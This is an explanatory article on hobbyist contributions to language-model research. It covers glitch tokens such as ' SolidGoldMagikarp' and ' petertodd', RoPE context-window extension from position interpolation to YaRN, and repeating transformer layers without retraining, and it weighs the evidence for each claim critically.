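Finally, they tested the 2% of tokens that ranked as most suspicious. They used repetitive prompts that would normally make a model very likely to print the token, and confirmed it as a glitch token if its probability never reached 1%. In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was confirmed this way.

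Because the makers of OLMo supplied token counts, the researchers could check the ranking against real training data. Across the whole range of frequencies, tokens that were rarer in OLMo's training text generally looked more suspicious. Testing the top 2% of the ranking confirmed 175 tokens, and testing the entire vocabulary raised the total to 191. This is the best direct evidence for the under-training explanation.

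Comparing models that share a tokenizer provides a second test:

| Tokenizer | Model | Was the model's training text similar to the tokenizer's? | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | probably | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | less so | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | less so | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | yes, the same dataset | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | yes, the same dataset | 14 |
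| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 7B | no | 178 |

OLMo has more than ten times as many confirmed tokens as the two models whose training text matched the tokenizer, though the models differ in other ways too. " SolidGoldMagikarp" passed the test in GPT-2 but failed it in GPT-J and Phi-2. The token therefore seems to have become a serious problem only when developers reused GPT-2's vocabulary for models trained on other text.

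A single document can also create glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one file of solutions to a word game in the published data used to build its tokenizer.

Their method has since become a routine check. *MUTANT* (2025), which proposes a tokenizer for Indian languages, uses it to show that its tokenizer wastes fewer tokens than a standard one. Other researchers have built different detectors. GlitchMiner, for example, looks for tokens that make the model's output especially uncertain, according to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025).

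*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures, with 12% to 20% of the vocabulary failing in ten open models. But it also counts a token as a glitch if the model can't spell it or miscounts its characters. Models receive whole tokens, so they often struggle with letters even in common words. Most of these failures are therefore probably much milder than the ones Rumbelow and Watkins found.

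Glitch tokens can often be repaired by splitting them into smaller tokens. In one example, a model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the prompt said "fort awesome". GlitchPatch replaces the glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same string and that the model handles well, without changing the text or the model's weights. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average.

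Splitting a token makes spelling and counting easier, so that figure alone is weak evidence of under-training. But the repair also worked for 82% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat. In those cases the models could handle the string, so the problem was the token that represented it.

The label "glitch token" now covers some unrelated oddities. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus 5. The post describes strange replies to the prompt "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else. Hruss attributes these replies to Claude treating the prompt as unfinished and continuing it, which doesn't require a badly trained token.

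### Tracing single tokens

Amateurs continued to investigate individual tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins had written that the origin of " practition" would probably remain a mystery, but the LessWrong post *A new class of glitch tokens* explains it by searching OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The string occurs there as a separate token only 13 times, mostly in misspellings and words broken across lines. Like "fa" in the example above, it is a leftover fragment, because " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens.

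The post also uses the tokens' numbers as clues. The program numbers tokens roughly in the order it creates them. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, so the shorter string almost never occurred without "Fan" after it.

"GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" are further apart, at 42,202 and 43,453. This may be because Reddit often writes usernames as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", with no space before "Solid", so these occurrences counted towards "GoldMagikarp" but not towards the longer token. The post suggests that the program read more of the user's comments later on, which is unlikely because byte-pair encoding normally counts pairs across the whole sample before each merge.

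The author doubts that developers excluded most glitch tokens from GPT-2's training data. One of them, a string of 64 garbled characters, appears 9,468 times in OpenWebText. This fits Land and Bartolo's finding that GPT-2 has fewer bad tokens than GPT-J, and that several of them are fragments of usernames. Under-training therefore has at least two causes. The tokenizer and the model may be trained on different text, and merging can leave fragments behind even when the text is the same.

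### What odd tokens reveal about training data

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers but not its training data, so outsiders have used the tokens to learn about the data. The vocabulary introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 contains many phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography websites. Such phrases must have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but the model may not have learned from them. GPT-3's vocabulary included SolidGoldMagikarp, which the model apparently rarely saw in training.

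OpenAI released the weights of GPT-oss in August 2025, which let Lennart Finke test the model directly. GPT-oss uses the same tokens as GPT-5. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Finke reports that about 936 tokens have very short embeddings, probably because they never occurred in training. They include reserved tokens and bytes that valid text doesn't use. Surprisingly, the Chinese spam phrases had unusually long embeddings, which Finke couldn't fully explain. Searching for short embeddings can therefore miss some glitch tokens.

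Finke then asked GPT-5 four times to translate each of the Chinese phrases with the longest embeddings. The model receives each phrase as a single token and can't work out its meaning from the characters, so it can translate it reliably only if it learned something about that token in training. Of the 49 phrases listed, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and never translated 19 correctly. Claude, which Finke used as a control, translated all 49 correctly.

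The 18 successes are good evidence that those phrases were in GPT-5's training data. The 19 failures are weaker evidence that the other phrases were absent, because a phrase may appear a few times in the data without the model learning what it means. One of Finke's other examples suggests such partial learning. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 wrote a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam.

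The test doesn't show where the phrases came from. Finke suspected GitHub, a code-sharing site that hosts both spam and lists of words to block. The models were more likely to recognise phrases with more search results there, with a rank correlation of 0.45, but phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too.

Glitch tokens can also hint that one model was built from another. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This supported existing suspicions that Mistral had built the model from Llama 2.

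### The " petertodd" token

Watkins became most interested in " petertodd". When he told GPT-3 to repeat the token "immediately!", the model spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" in hyphenated capitals. Watkins (2023) argues in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* that technical theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but not why the behaviour took this form. He came to see the token as representing a "Universal Antagonist".

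His best evidence comes from counting replies to repeated questions. He asked one GPT-3 model 250 times which character in the Bible was most closely related to " petertodd", and 112 replies named Satan, the Devil, Lucifer or the Antichrist. When he asked the same question about the television series Doctor Who, 151 of 250 replies named the Master, its main villain.

He also ran controls on a later model, asking what would happen if " petertodd" steered human civilisation. Almost 60% of the replies mentioned AI or algorithms, compared with about 4% for the made-up name "petertogg" and for the glitch token " gmaxwell". The models had some stable associations with " petertodd" that not every glitch token shared.

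In 2,000 attempts to get a poem about " petertodd" from the later model, 52% of the poems mentioned a second token, " Leilan", instead. Some stories paired the two as opposing cosmic forces. The models often described Leilan as a mother goddess, but the word "goddess" appeared in 93% of one model's descriptions and only 43% of another's. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* overstates this when it reports that the AI "consistently" portrayed Leilan as the divine feminine.

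The symbolic reading relies mostly on selected outputs, although Watkins also published large uncurated files. Some of his prompts encouraged dramatic answers. For example, he asked for interviews with "the deity" petertodd, and in another case he put the model's phrase "a self-modifying loop" back into the prompt before generating more text. A language model given an almost meaningless name in such a prompt will probably continue with familiar material about gods and monsters.

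The supposed meaning also changed across models. The later model matched " petertodd" with the priest Melchizedek in the Bible and the robot C-3PO in Star Wars, and described the token as a hero where earlier models had described an anti-hero. Watkins attributes this to training that made the model more agreeable. If so, the associations are a product of each model's training and give no reason to think that the token has a deeper meaning.

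Watkins found ordinary sources for much of the imagery. The username almost certainly belongs to the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd and probably appeared mostly in online arguments about cryptocurrency. Even a few hostile passages in the training data could have given the token a hostile association, which would not be evidence about Todd himself.

Leilan is a character in Puzzle & Dragons who fights Satan in fan fiction. Nostalgebraist, who devised the logit lens, found garbled logs from the game in the public part of the text used to build the vocabulary. Syria also has an archaeological site called Tell Leilan, which probably explains why one model connected the name with Mesopotamian goddesses.

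A fairer test would use the same questions with all 133 original glitch tokens and have people rate the replies without knowing which token produced them. Nobody can now run it on the original models. Watkins (2024), in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, reports that GPT-3's replies had already changed by late 2023. In early 2023, one string of question marks and hyphens had produced the same insult every time. By the end of the year, it did so in only about 3% of attempts. In the rest, GPT-3 repeated the string, which Watkins had believed it could not do. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, and GPT-4's vocabulary has no " petertodd" token.

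## Hobbyists who lengthened the context window

GPT-3 couldn't repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" because training had barely updated that token's vector. Language models can have similar trouble with positions they never saw in training. A model trained only on texts of up to 2,048 tokens has never processed a token at position 3,000. In 2023 this was a nuisance for people who ran LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, at home. LLaMA's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, and a long role-play soon filled it.

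Many of these hobbyists used LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on one's own computer. In the summer of 2023, two of them, known by the pseudonyms kaiokendev and bloc97, published ways to lengthen the context window. Kaiokendev's method changed one line of code, and bloc97's changed three. Both knew the research literature well, so they were outsiders mainly because they worked without a laboratory's computers or colleagues.

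### Past the last familiar position

A model given text longer than its training window broke down completely, rather than just ignoring the earliest text. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, by Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta (2023), reports that a model trained with a 2,048-token window can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is only 100 tokens earlier. In their tests on books, the perplexity of the smallest LLaMA model (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens) rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096.

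Fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) hardly helped. After 10,000 steps on longer texts, the model could retrieve a number from at most 2,560 tokens back.

### Rotary position embedding

To decide how much one token should draw on another, attention computes a query vector for the first and a key vector for the second. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This score takes no account of word order, so LLaMA adds it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), a method that Jianlin Su and others introduced in 2021. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow:

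angle = position × θᵢ, where θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the length of the vector and b, the base, is 10,000. In the smallest LLaMA model d is 128, which gives 64 pairs, numbered from i = 0 to 63. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, a pair contributes this much to the score:

(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) · cos((m − n)θ) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) · sin((m − n)θ)

The positions appear only as the difference m − n, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are rather than on their absolute positions in the text.

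The pairs turn at very different speeds, like the hands of a clock. Pair 0 turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle about every 6.3 tokens, which helps distinguish neighbouring tokens. Pair 63 takes about 54,400 tokens to complete a circle. Over 2,048 tokens it turns by less than 14 degrees, so the model never learns what a larger angle in that pair means.

Chen and colleagues explain the breakdown by noting that the score is a sum of many waves. Training can make the waves cancel out at every distance up to 2,048 without controlling their sum at longer distances. In their illustration, a curve that stays between about −1 and 1 in the trained range exceeds 8,000 outside it. They fitted the curve to random points instead of taking it from LLaMA, so it shows that scores can grow this sharply but doesn't establish that LLaMA's did.

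### Dividing every position

kaiokendev reached a solution by trial and error. Fine-tuning on longer texts hadn't worked, and neither had randomising or shifting the position numbers. A talk by the researcher Ofir Press then suggested that models might memorise positions instead of learning a general rule for distance. To test this, kaiokendev restarted the numbering after 2,048, and a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights stayed coherent beyond 3,000 tokens, although it produced gibberish just after a restart. Giving each block of four tokens the same position worked better. The final version simply multiplied every position by ¼.

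Chen and colleagues independently arrived at the same method, which they called position interpolation:

new position = position / s

The stretch factor s is the new window divided by the old one. With s = 4, token 8,000 gets position 2,000, and every angle stays within the range the model was trained on. Fractional positions such as 0.25 work in the formula because an arrow can turn by any angle. Chen's team heard about kaiokendev's post just before releasing their paper and cited it as concurrent work. kaiokendev added a note about the team's paper on 27 June.

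Meta had the computing power to test the idea properly. At 8,192 tokens, dividing the positions cut perplexity from over 1,000 to 16.1 without any fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, perplexity fell to 6.95, compared with 7.69 for a model fine-tuned for 10,000 steps without dividing the positions. The team also tested whether models could retrieve a five-digit number hidden in repetitive text. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, models with windows of up to 32,768 tokens could retrieve it from anywhere in the window, though the team required them to succeed only one time in five at each distance.

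The method makes the positions of nearby words harder to tell apart. With s = 4, the angle between adjacent tokens in the fastest pair shrinks from 57 degrees to 14. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% with a window of 8,192 and to 64.7% with one of 32,768. Chen and colleagues suggest that these questions may require close attention to word order, which fits the larger drop with the longer window. The fine-tuning text also mattered, as the model with the 8,192 window scored 75.5% when fine-tuned on a different dataset.

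### Changing the base

bloc97 thought that slowing all the pairs equally was a mistake. In *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, a post on LocalLLaMA, bloc97 left the positions alone and changed the base:

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

For d = 128 and s = 4, the new base is 10,000 × 4^(128/126), or about 40,900. The odd exponent makes the slowest pair slow down by exactly s. That pair has i = 63, so the requirement is

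b′^(126/128) = s · b^(126/128)

and solving for b′ gives the formula. The fastest pair has i = 0, and any base raised to the power 0 is 1, so its speed doesn't change. Pair i slows down by a factor of s^(i/63):

| Pair | Tokens per full turn, original | Positions divided by 4 | New base of 40,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 32 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,270 |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

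bloc97 tested this on 40 long prompts, without any fine-tuning. Setting the factor in the formula to 8 gave about the same increase in the window as kaiokendev's division by 4, with much lower perplexity. bloc97 had no resources to fine-tune a model and wrote, "I just derived this formula during lunch".

### From Reddit posts to YaRN

Another user, emozilla, soon proposed letting the factor grow with the text. *LLM Context Length Extension*, an online guide, quotes emozilla's post, which credits kaiokendev with the original idea. The factor is

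s = max(1, current length / original window)

so a text that fits the original window gets the original model, and the stretching increases only as the text outgrows it.

bloc97 then posted a correction on GitHub that treats fast and slow pairs separately. For each pair, it counts how many full turns the pair makes within the original window. A pair that makes more than 32 turns keeps its speed, a pair that makes less than one slows down by the full factor s, and those in between get a mixture. In LLaMA this leaves 17 pairs untouched, slows 23 fully and blends the other 24.

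The last addition was a change to the attention scores themselves. Dividing them by a constant t before the model turns them into proportions makes attention more concentrated when t is below 1. The best value of t followed a simple curve for every LLaMA model tested:

√(1/t) = 0.1 · ln(s) + 1

For s = 4, this multiplies the scores by about 1.3. The curve was fitted to measurements rather than derived from theory. For Mistral 7B, EleutherAI's blog post on the method gives a curve with 0.07 in place of 0.1.

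*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", combined the separate treatment of pairs with the change to the scores. The paper's contact addresses begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", and it cites the Reddit posts and kaiokendev's blog. By then the two lead authors were at Nous Research, a company that develops open models, and a co-author had posts at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. The first announcement in *llama* (cebtenzzre, 2023), a GitHub discussion about adding these methods to a program for running models at home, dates from 31 August 2023. The team presented *YaRN* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024.

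The paper compares all four methods on the smallest LLaMA model. The first three columns of figures give perplexity (lower is better) on ten long mathematical documents. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with short questions. The original model scored 35.7% on it, and guessing gives 25%.

| Method | 8,192 tokens, s = 4, no fine-tuning | 16,384 tokens, s = 16, fine-tuned | 32,768 tokens, s = 16, fine-tuned | MMLU, s = 16, fine-tuned |
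|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing positions | 6.18 | 3.97 | 3.57 | 25.9% |
| New base | over 10 | 3.21 | 8.49 | 27.7% |
| Pairs treated separately | 4.11 | 3.12 | 2.81 | 32.7% |
| YaRN | 3.65 | 3.09 | 2.77 | 30.0% |

Most of the gain after fine-tuning came from treating the pairs separately. The change to the scores helped most without fine-tuning, and the MMLU result was slightly worse with it.

The team also extended Llama 2's window from 4,096 tokens to 131,072 with 600 training steps on texts half that long. Perplexity fell as texts grew to about 98,000 tokens and was only very slightly higher at the full length. The 7-billion-weight model found a hidden number 99.4% of the time, but its MMLU score dropped from 43.8% to 41.7%. When doubling Llama 2's window, YaRN took 400 steps to reach almost the same perplexity that position interpolation reached in 1,000.

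### Where the first post claimed too much

bloc97's main observation holds up. At 8,192 tokens without fine-tuning, the new base with a factor of 8 had a perplexity of 4.24 in the later tests, compared with 6.18 for dividing positions by 4.

bloc97 also wrote that all positions remained "perfectly distinguishable" even if the window were stretched a million times, to about two billion tokens. Later analysis by Peng and colleagues contradicts the idea that such a window would be usable. They found that the new base rotates some pairs of dimensions to angles outside the trained range, so the window grows by less than the scale factor s, and the right factor has to be found by experiment.

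Pair 45, for example, makes half a turn over 2,048 tokens in training. Setting s = 4 in the formula slows it by a factor of only 2.7, so over 8,192 tokens it makes three quarters of a turn and reaches angles that did not occur in training. With s = 8 it makes 0.45 of a turn, which is within the trained range. This is probably why bloc97 needed s = 8 to get a window four times as long.

Distinguishable positions are not enough for a model to handle longer text. Unmodified RoPE also gives tokens 2,900 and 3,000 different angles, but LLaMA still fails there because it hasn't learned to use those angles.

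bloc97 expected fine-tuning to improve the method further. It did improve, but Peng and colleagues concluded that it came out behind position interpolation after fine-tuning. Their own figures are more mixed. The new base did better up to 16,384 tokens and much worse at the full 32,768. A comment in the GitHub discussion held that the method "does not converge when fine-tuning", which is too strong given those figures. *Giraffe* (2023), a separate comparison from the same month, found dividing positions to be the best way of extending the window.

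bloc97's post also misread Meta's paper, citing its figure of 600 as support for a limit on how far one can stretch a model's context window. The figure compares two mathematical bounds on attention scores, one for interpolated positions and one for positions beyond the trained range.

### What neural tangent kernel theory explains

The "NTK" in the post's title stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how very wide networks learn. In 2020 researchers used it to show that a network has trouble learning fine detail from a plain coordinate, and does much better when the coordinate is encoded as slow and fast waves. RoPE also converts a single number, the position, into slow and fast waves. bloc97 reasoned that slowing the fast waves would make it harder for a model to tell nearby tokens apart.

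The theory led to good practical advice. Both later methods leave the fastest pairs unchanged, and both lost much less accuracy on MMLU than dividing positions did. But the theory concerns what a network can learn during training, and bloc97's most surprising result involved no training. The formula doesn't follow uniquely from the theory either, since Peng and colleagues describe changing the base as the simplest of many ways to spread the slowing across the pairs.

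The theory also can't easily explain why changing the base failed at 32,768 tokens and treating the pairs separately did not. Both methods preserve the fast pairs but treat the slower ones differently. Counting turns accounts for that difference, so it better explains when these methods work. The theory is best seen as the analogy that led bloc97 to a useful experiment.

### How the models represent position

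kaiokendev's restarted numbering is good evidence that unfamiliar positions caused much of the breakdown. The model and the length of the text stayed the same, and only the position numbers changed. Because these experiments altered a step inside the model, they say more about its workings than varying prompts could have done.

Dividing position numbers by 4 produces fractional positions that never occurred in training, yet LLaMA still worked to some extent before any fine-tuning. This doesn't support the idea that it had memorised each position separately. It had apparently learned something smooth enough to work between the positions it was trained on, but not beyond them.

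Peng and colleagues inferred that the slow pairs let a model work out where a token is in the text, even though RoPE is meant to encode only the distance between tokens. A pair that never completes a turn in training has a different angle for every distance from the first token, so the model can use that token as a fixed point. Fast pairs repeat too often for this and indicate only local order. If they are right, stretching should leave the fast pairs unchanged and keep the slow ones within the range of angles seen in training, which is what YaRN does.

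Its low perplexity fits this account, but the team didn't examine activations to check whether the model uses the pairs this way. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) did examine models' internal vectors, isolating the part that carries position. Unfamiliar position vectors tended to make attention collapse. Methods that extend the window stretched the familiar vectors over the longer text by close to the intended factor. These internal measurements support interpolation as a whole, but they aren't evidence that fast and slow pairs play different roles.

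Changing the base, as bloc97 had done, also proved useful in later work. *Untie the Knots* (2024) sets its model's base according to a finding by Men and colleagues that each context length requires a certain minimum base.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The developers' own reports confirm that YaRN became a standard tool. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to extend its model's context window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used the same limits that the YaRN team had found for LLaMA, 32 turns for fast pairs and one turn for slow pairs. OpenAI cites the YaRN paper in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 combines both of the hobbyists' later ideas, using a larger base up to 32,000 tokens and YaRN beyond that.

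Newer models often apply YaRN to only some of their layers. Many of their layers use a sliding window, where each token can attend only to fairly recent tokens. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI compared several methods and got the best results by using YaRN only in the layers that attend to the whole text. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement for extending the context window from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. This makes sense if unfamiliar distances are the problem, because sliding-window layers never encounter them.

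The promise of a long window for very little training has held up less well. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports that methods with minimal training, including YaRN, fail even a simple test of finding one fact in a long text. The YaRN team's near-perfect score came from a test that hid a number among a few repeated sentences, which is probably easier. Developers now train for much longer. The YaRN team used about 2.5 billion tokens of training to reach a window of 131,072 tokens, while the Olmo 3 team used 50 billion for its smaller model and 100 billion for its larger one. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that models using plain YaRN still lose accuracy at lengths they weren't trained on.

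Some developers have begun to do without rotary embedding (RoPE) in long texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared YaRN with DroPE, which removes RoPE while extending the window. Both worked well, but DroPE was clearly better at the longest lengths, and the released model uses it. The team attributes this advantage partly to the model's other layers, which process tokens in order and so carry information about position without rotation.

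## Repeating layers without retraining

In 2024 David Noel Ng changed the order in which a model runs its layers, without changing the layers themselves. He had a version of Alibaba's Qwen2-72B run seven of its middle layers twice, and the resulting model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weights models on the website Hugging Face. Ng explained the method almost two years later in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026).

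Ng had spent about five years at a neurobiology institute but had no post in AI. He called himself a hobbyist with no official affiliation when posting on Hacker News as dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*. He had wanted to publish a paper but gave up and started a blog instead, which he said someone might cite.

### Why a layer can run twice

If h is the residual stream as it enters a block of layers and F(h) is everything the block adds to it, then

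one pass: h + F(h)

two passes: h + F(h) + F(h + F(h))

The arithmetic still works, but it is less obvious that the model should still write sensible text. In training, layer 45 received vectors only from layer 44, and Ng's change also gives it vectors from layer 51. The logit lens suggests that the layers in many models use roughly the same coordinates, so layer 45 may still be able to use these vectors.

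Hobbyists already knew that a model could still work after some of its layers were repeated. In November 2023 a Hugging Face user called Alpindale released Goliath-120b, which interleaves layers from two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. It runs the first 16 layers of one model, goes back to layer 8 of the other, and keeps switching and stepping back until it has run 137 layers. Ng didn't think Goliath was a breakthrough in quality, but was astonished that it worked at all. One commenter on his announcement recalled that small creators made these stacked models mostly for entertainment, so researchers were unlikely to notice them. Professionals also duplicated layers around that time to make SOLAR 10.7B, but they trained the enlarged model further.

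### The scan

Ng's procedure has two settings, i and j. The model runs layers 0 to j − 1, jumps back to layer i, and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. Qwen2-72B has 80 layers, which gives 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 possible blocks of layers to repeat. Ng tested them on two RTX 4090 gaming cards, using compressed weights.

Running the leaderboard's own tests on every block would have taken years, so he chose two quick ones. The first had 16 arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number. The model had to answer without writing out any steps and got partial credit for close answers. The second used scenarios from EQ-Bench, in which the model estimates how strongly a character would feel various emotions.

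The best block was layers 45 to 51. Repeating it makes each token about 9% more expensive to compute. Ng applied it to another user's fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and submitted that to the leaderboard. His article gives the changes as percentages of the original scores, so a rise of 3.6 points on one test appears as 17.72%. Working backwards gives these scores:

| Test | Original | Block repeated |
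|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.33 | 58.77 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 36.03 | 38.97 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 20.15 | 23.72 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 49.05 | 49.20 |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 |

Repeating the block added 1.1 points to an already strong model's score, mostly through gains on MATH and MuSR. Ng announced that all the benchmarks had improved, but the IFEval score fell.

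Ng hadn't used these six tests to choose the block, so the leaderboard scores are much better evidence than the scores from his scan. But they still come from one model, with no estimate of how much they vary by chance. By early 2026 the top four models on the leaderboard were all derived from his, with averages of up to 52.08, but other people had trained them further. To find out how much the repeated layers contributed to those scores, someone would have to give the original 80-layer model the same training.

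### Ng's functional units

Ng had first tried repeating single layers, which almost always made the model worse. He concluded that the layers in a good block are like the steps of a recipe, so repeating one achieves little, but repeating the whole block gives the model a second attempt. On this view, training forms multi-layer units, each of which performs a complete operation and works only when its layers are kept together.

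Ng's other evidence came from a newer model, GLM-4.7. Repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved the model's arithmetic only if the block ended about eight to eleven layers later. Ng took the edges of this range to be the boundaries of a unit. But he measured only the model's answers after changing its internals, and didn't examine what the layers computed.

Ng's second article, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, applies the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. He acknowledged that 16 questions were too few for final claims, and retested 397 arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional scenarios. Four of them offered the best scores for their size:

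| Layers run twice | Arithmetic gain | Emotional gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| 31–33 | 0.021 | 0.097 | 0.118 |
| 30–34 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| 26–33 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.129 |

Ng argues that his theory predicts this, with a small unit somewhere around layers 30 to 34. However, repeating layer 33 alone provides 87% of the gain from repeating the eight-layer block, which is hard to reconcile with a unit that works only as a whole. Another hobbyist scanned a smaller Qwen model and titled the blog post *One Layer, +12%*.

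The larger tests also show how unreliable the small ones were. On the original emotional scenarios, repeating a single layer never raised the score by more than 0.013, but repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095 on the larger set. Repeating layers 24 to 34 had given the largest total gain of any single block in the scan, 0.210. Its gain on the larger tests must have been 0.129 or less, because otherwise it would be in the table, though the change of questions may explain some of the drop.

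### A replication with three layers

Within weeks of Ng's first article, another hobbyist tried the method on Devstral-24B and posted the results as *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. Running layers 12 to 14 twice also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 0.48 to 0.64, and on a programming test from 0.72 to 0.78. This contradicts Ng's claim that only blocks of about seven layers work, but it is consistent with his broader idea, because Devstral has half as many layers as Qwen2-72B and three layers are a similar share of the total.

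Each test had only 50 questions. The programming gain is three more correct answers and could easily be chance. The gain in logical deduction is far too large to be chance, but it may not reflect better reasoning. Each logical deduction question has five options, so the original model's score of 0.22 is about what guessing would give, which is suspiciously low for a model of this size. It may have worked out many answers but given them in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

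Academics have found this problem in related work. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026), a study prompted partly by Ng's blog, re-examined a system that decides which layers to skip or repeat for each question. Under the original test conditions, the system's advantage came only from repairing the format of the answers. With a prompt that already fixed the format, the system's first choice was to run the layers in the normal order.

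### Choosing the best of thousands

If none of the 3,240 blocks had a real effect and their scores varied independently by chance, the best score would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. A scan can therefore suggest a promising block, but that block's score will usually overstate how good it is. Ng's results don't look like pure noise, since neighbouring blocks formed coherent patches of good and bad scores. But neighbouring blocks share most of their layers, so they probably also get some of the same answers right by luck.

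In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026), an independent researcher, tried repeating 12 different blocks of layers in Mistral-7B. The best block raised the model's score on a small reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, which matches 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17. On 250 questions, repeating layers lowered the score from 52.8% to 47.2%. Panuganti suggests that the repetition strengthens particular reasoning skills while disrupting broader ones. But the 250 questions also tested reasoning, so it seems at least as likely that the best of the 12 blocks did well on the small test by chance.

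On the same 250 questions, four models with 3 billion weights or fewer gained between 0.4 and 10 points, while a Qwen model with 7.6 billion lost 1.6 points. Ng had instead expected larger models to benefit more, because he thought their functions were more clearly separated. However, Panuganti tested no model close to the size of Qwen2-72B.

### Units or more computation

Ng's theory predicts that the layers of a block have to run in sequence. A direct test changes only the order, keeping the layers and the amount of computation the same. A block of layers A, B and C can run as ABCABC, which repeats the whole block, or as AABBCC, which repeats each layer before moving to the next. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders and found broadly similar results in ordinary (dense) models. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of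 their weights for each token, AABBCC usually did better.

They used a gentler form of repetition than Ng's, because plain repetition usually made their models worse. Suppose a block normally moves one entry of the residual stream from 10 to 14. A second full pass might take it to about 18, a value that the later layers seldom met in training. The damped method takes two half steps instead:

h ← h + ½F(h), applied twice

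This moves the entry to 12 and then to about 14. If the block added the same amount both times, the result would be identical to a single normal pass, so any benefit comes from recalculating the second half of the change after making the first. Chen and colleagues report a best gain of 2.6 points, for a Qwen model on MMLU-Pro. Of 45 combinations of model and test, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points, 12 barely changed and six got worse. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest gains from repetition with a similar stabilising step.

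The most careful controls come from two Microsoft researchers, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*. They repeated a seven-layer window at 17 positions in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, using damping. Windows that started in the first seven layers ruined the model, those that started at layers 8 to 16 helped, and later ones had no effect or did harm. Every position added the same amount of computation, so extra computation is not enough by itself. The broad range of helpful positions also suggests that the layers do not form a unit with sharp boundaries, which should help at only one or two positions. Without damping, repeating seven of the middle layers cut the model's score on a mathematics test from 76.3% to 54.0%.

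Westerhoff and colleagues scanned the same model without damping and found the best block at layers 18 to 22, whereas Sukthanker and Cameron's best seven-layer block was layers 13 to 19. The two groups used different tests, so the disagreement isn't decisive, but it doesn't support the idea of a single reasoning unit. The evidence fits better with a middle region where each layer refines the vector a little and some extra refinement can help.

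A sceptic in the online discussion proposed a third explanation, that repeating layers merely disrupts some mechanism that was limiting the model's performance. If so, removing the layers should help too. In Westerhoff and colleagues' scan of Qwen3-8B, skipping layers was harmful until about layer 25 and roughly neutral after that, which counts against this explanation for that model.

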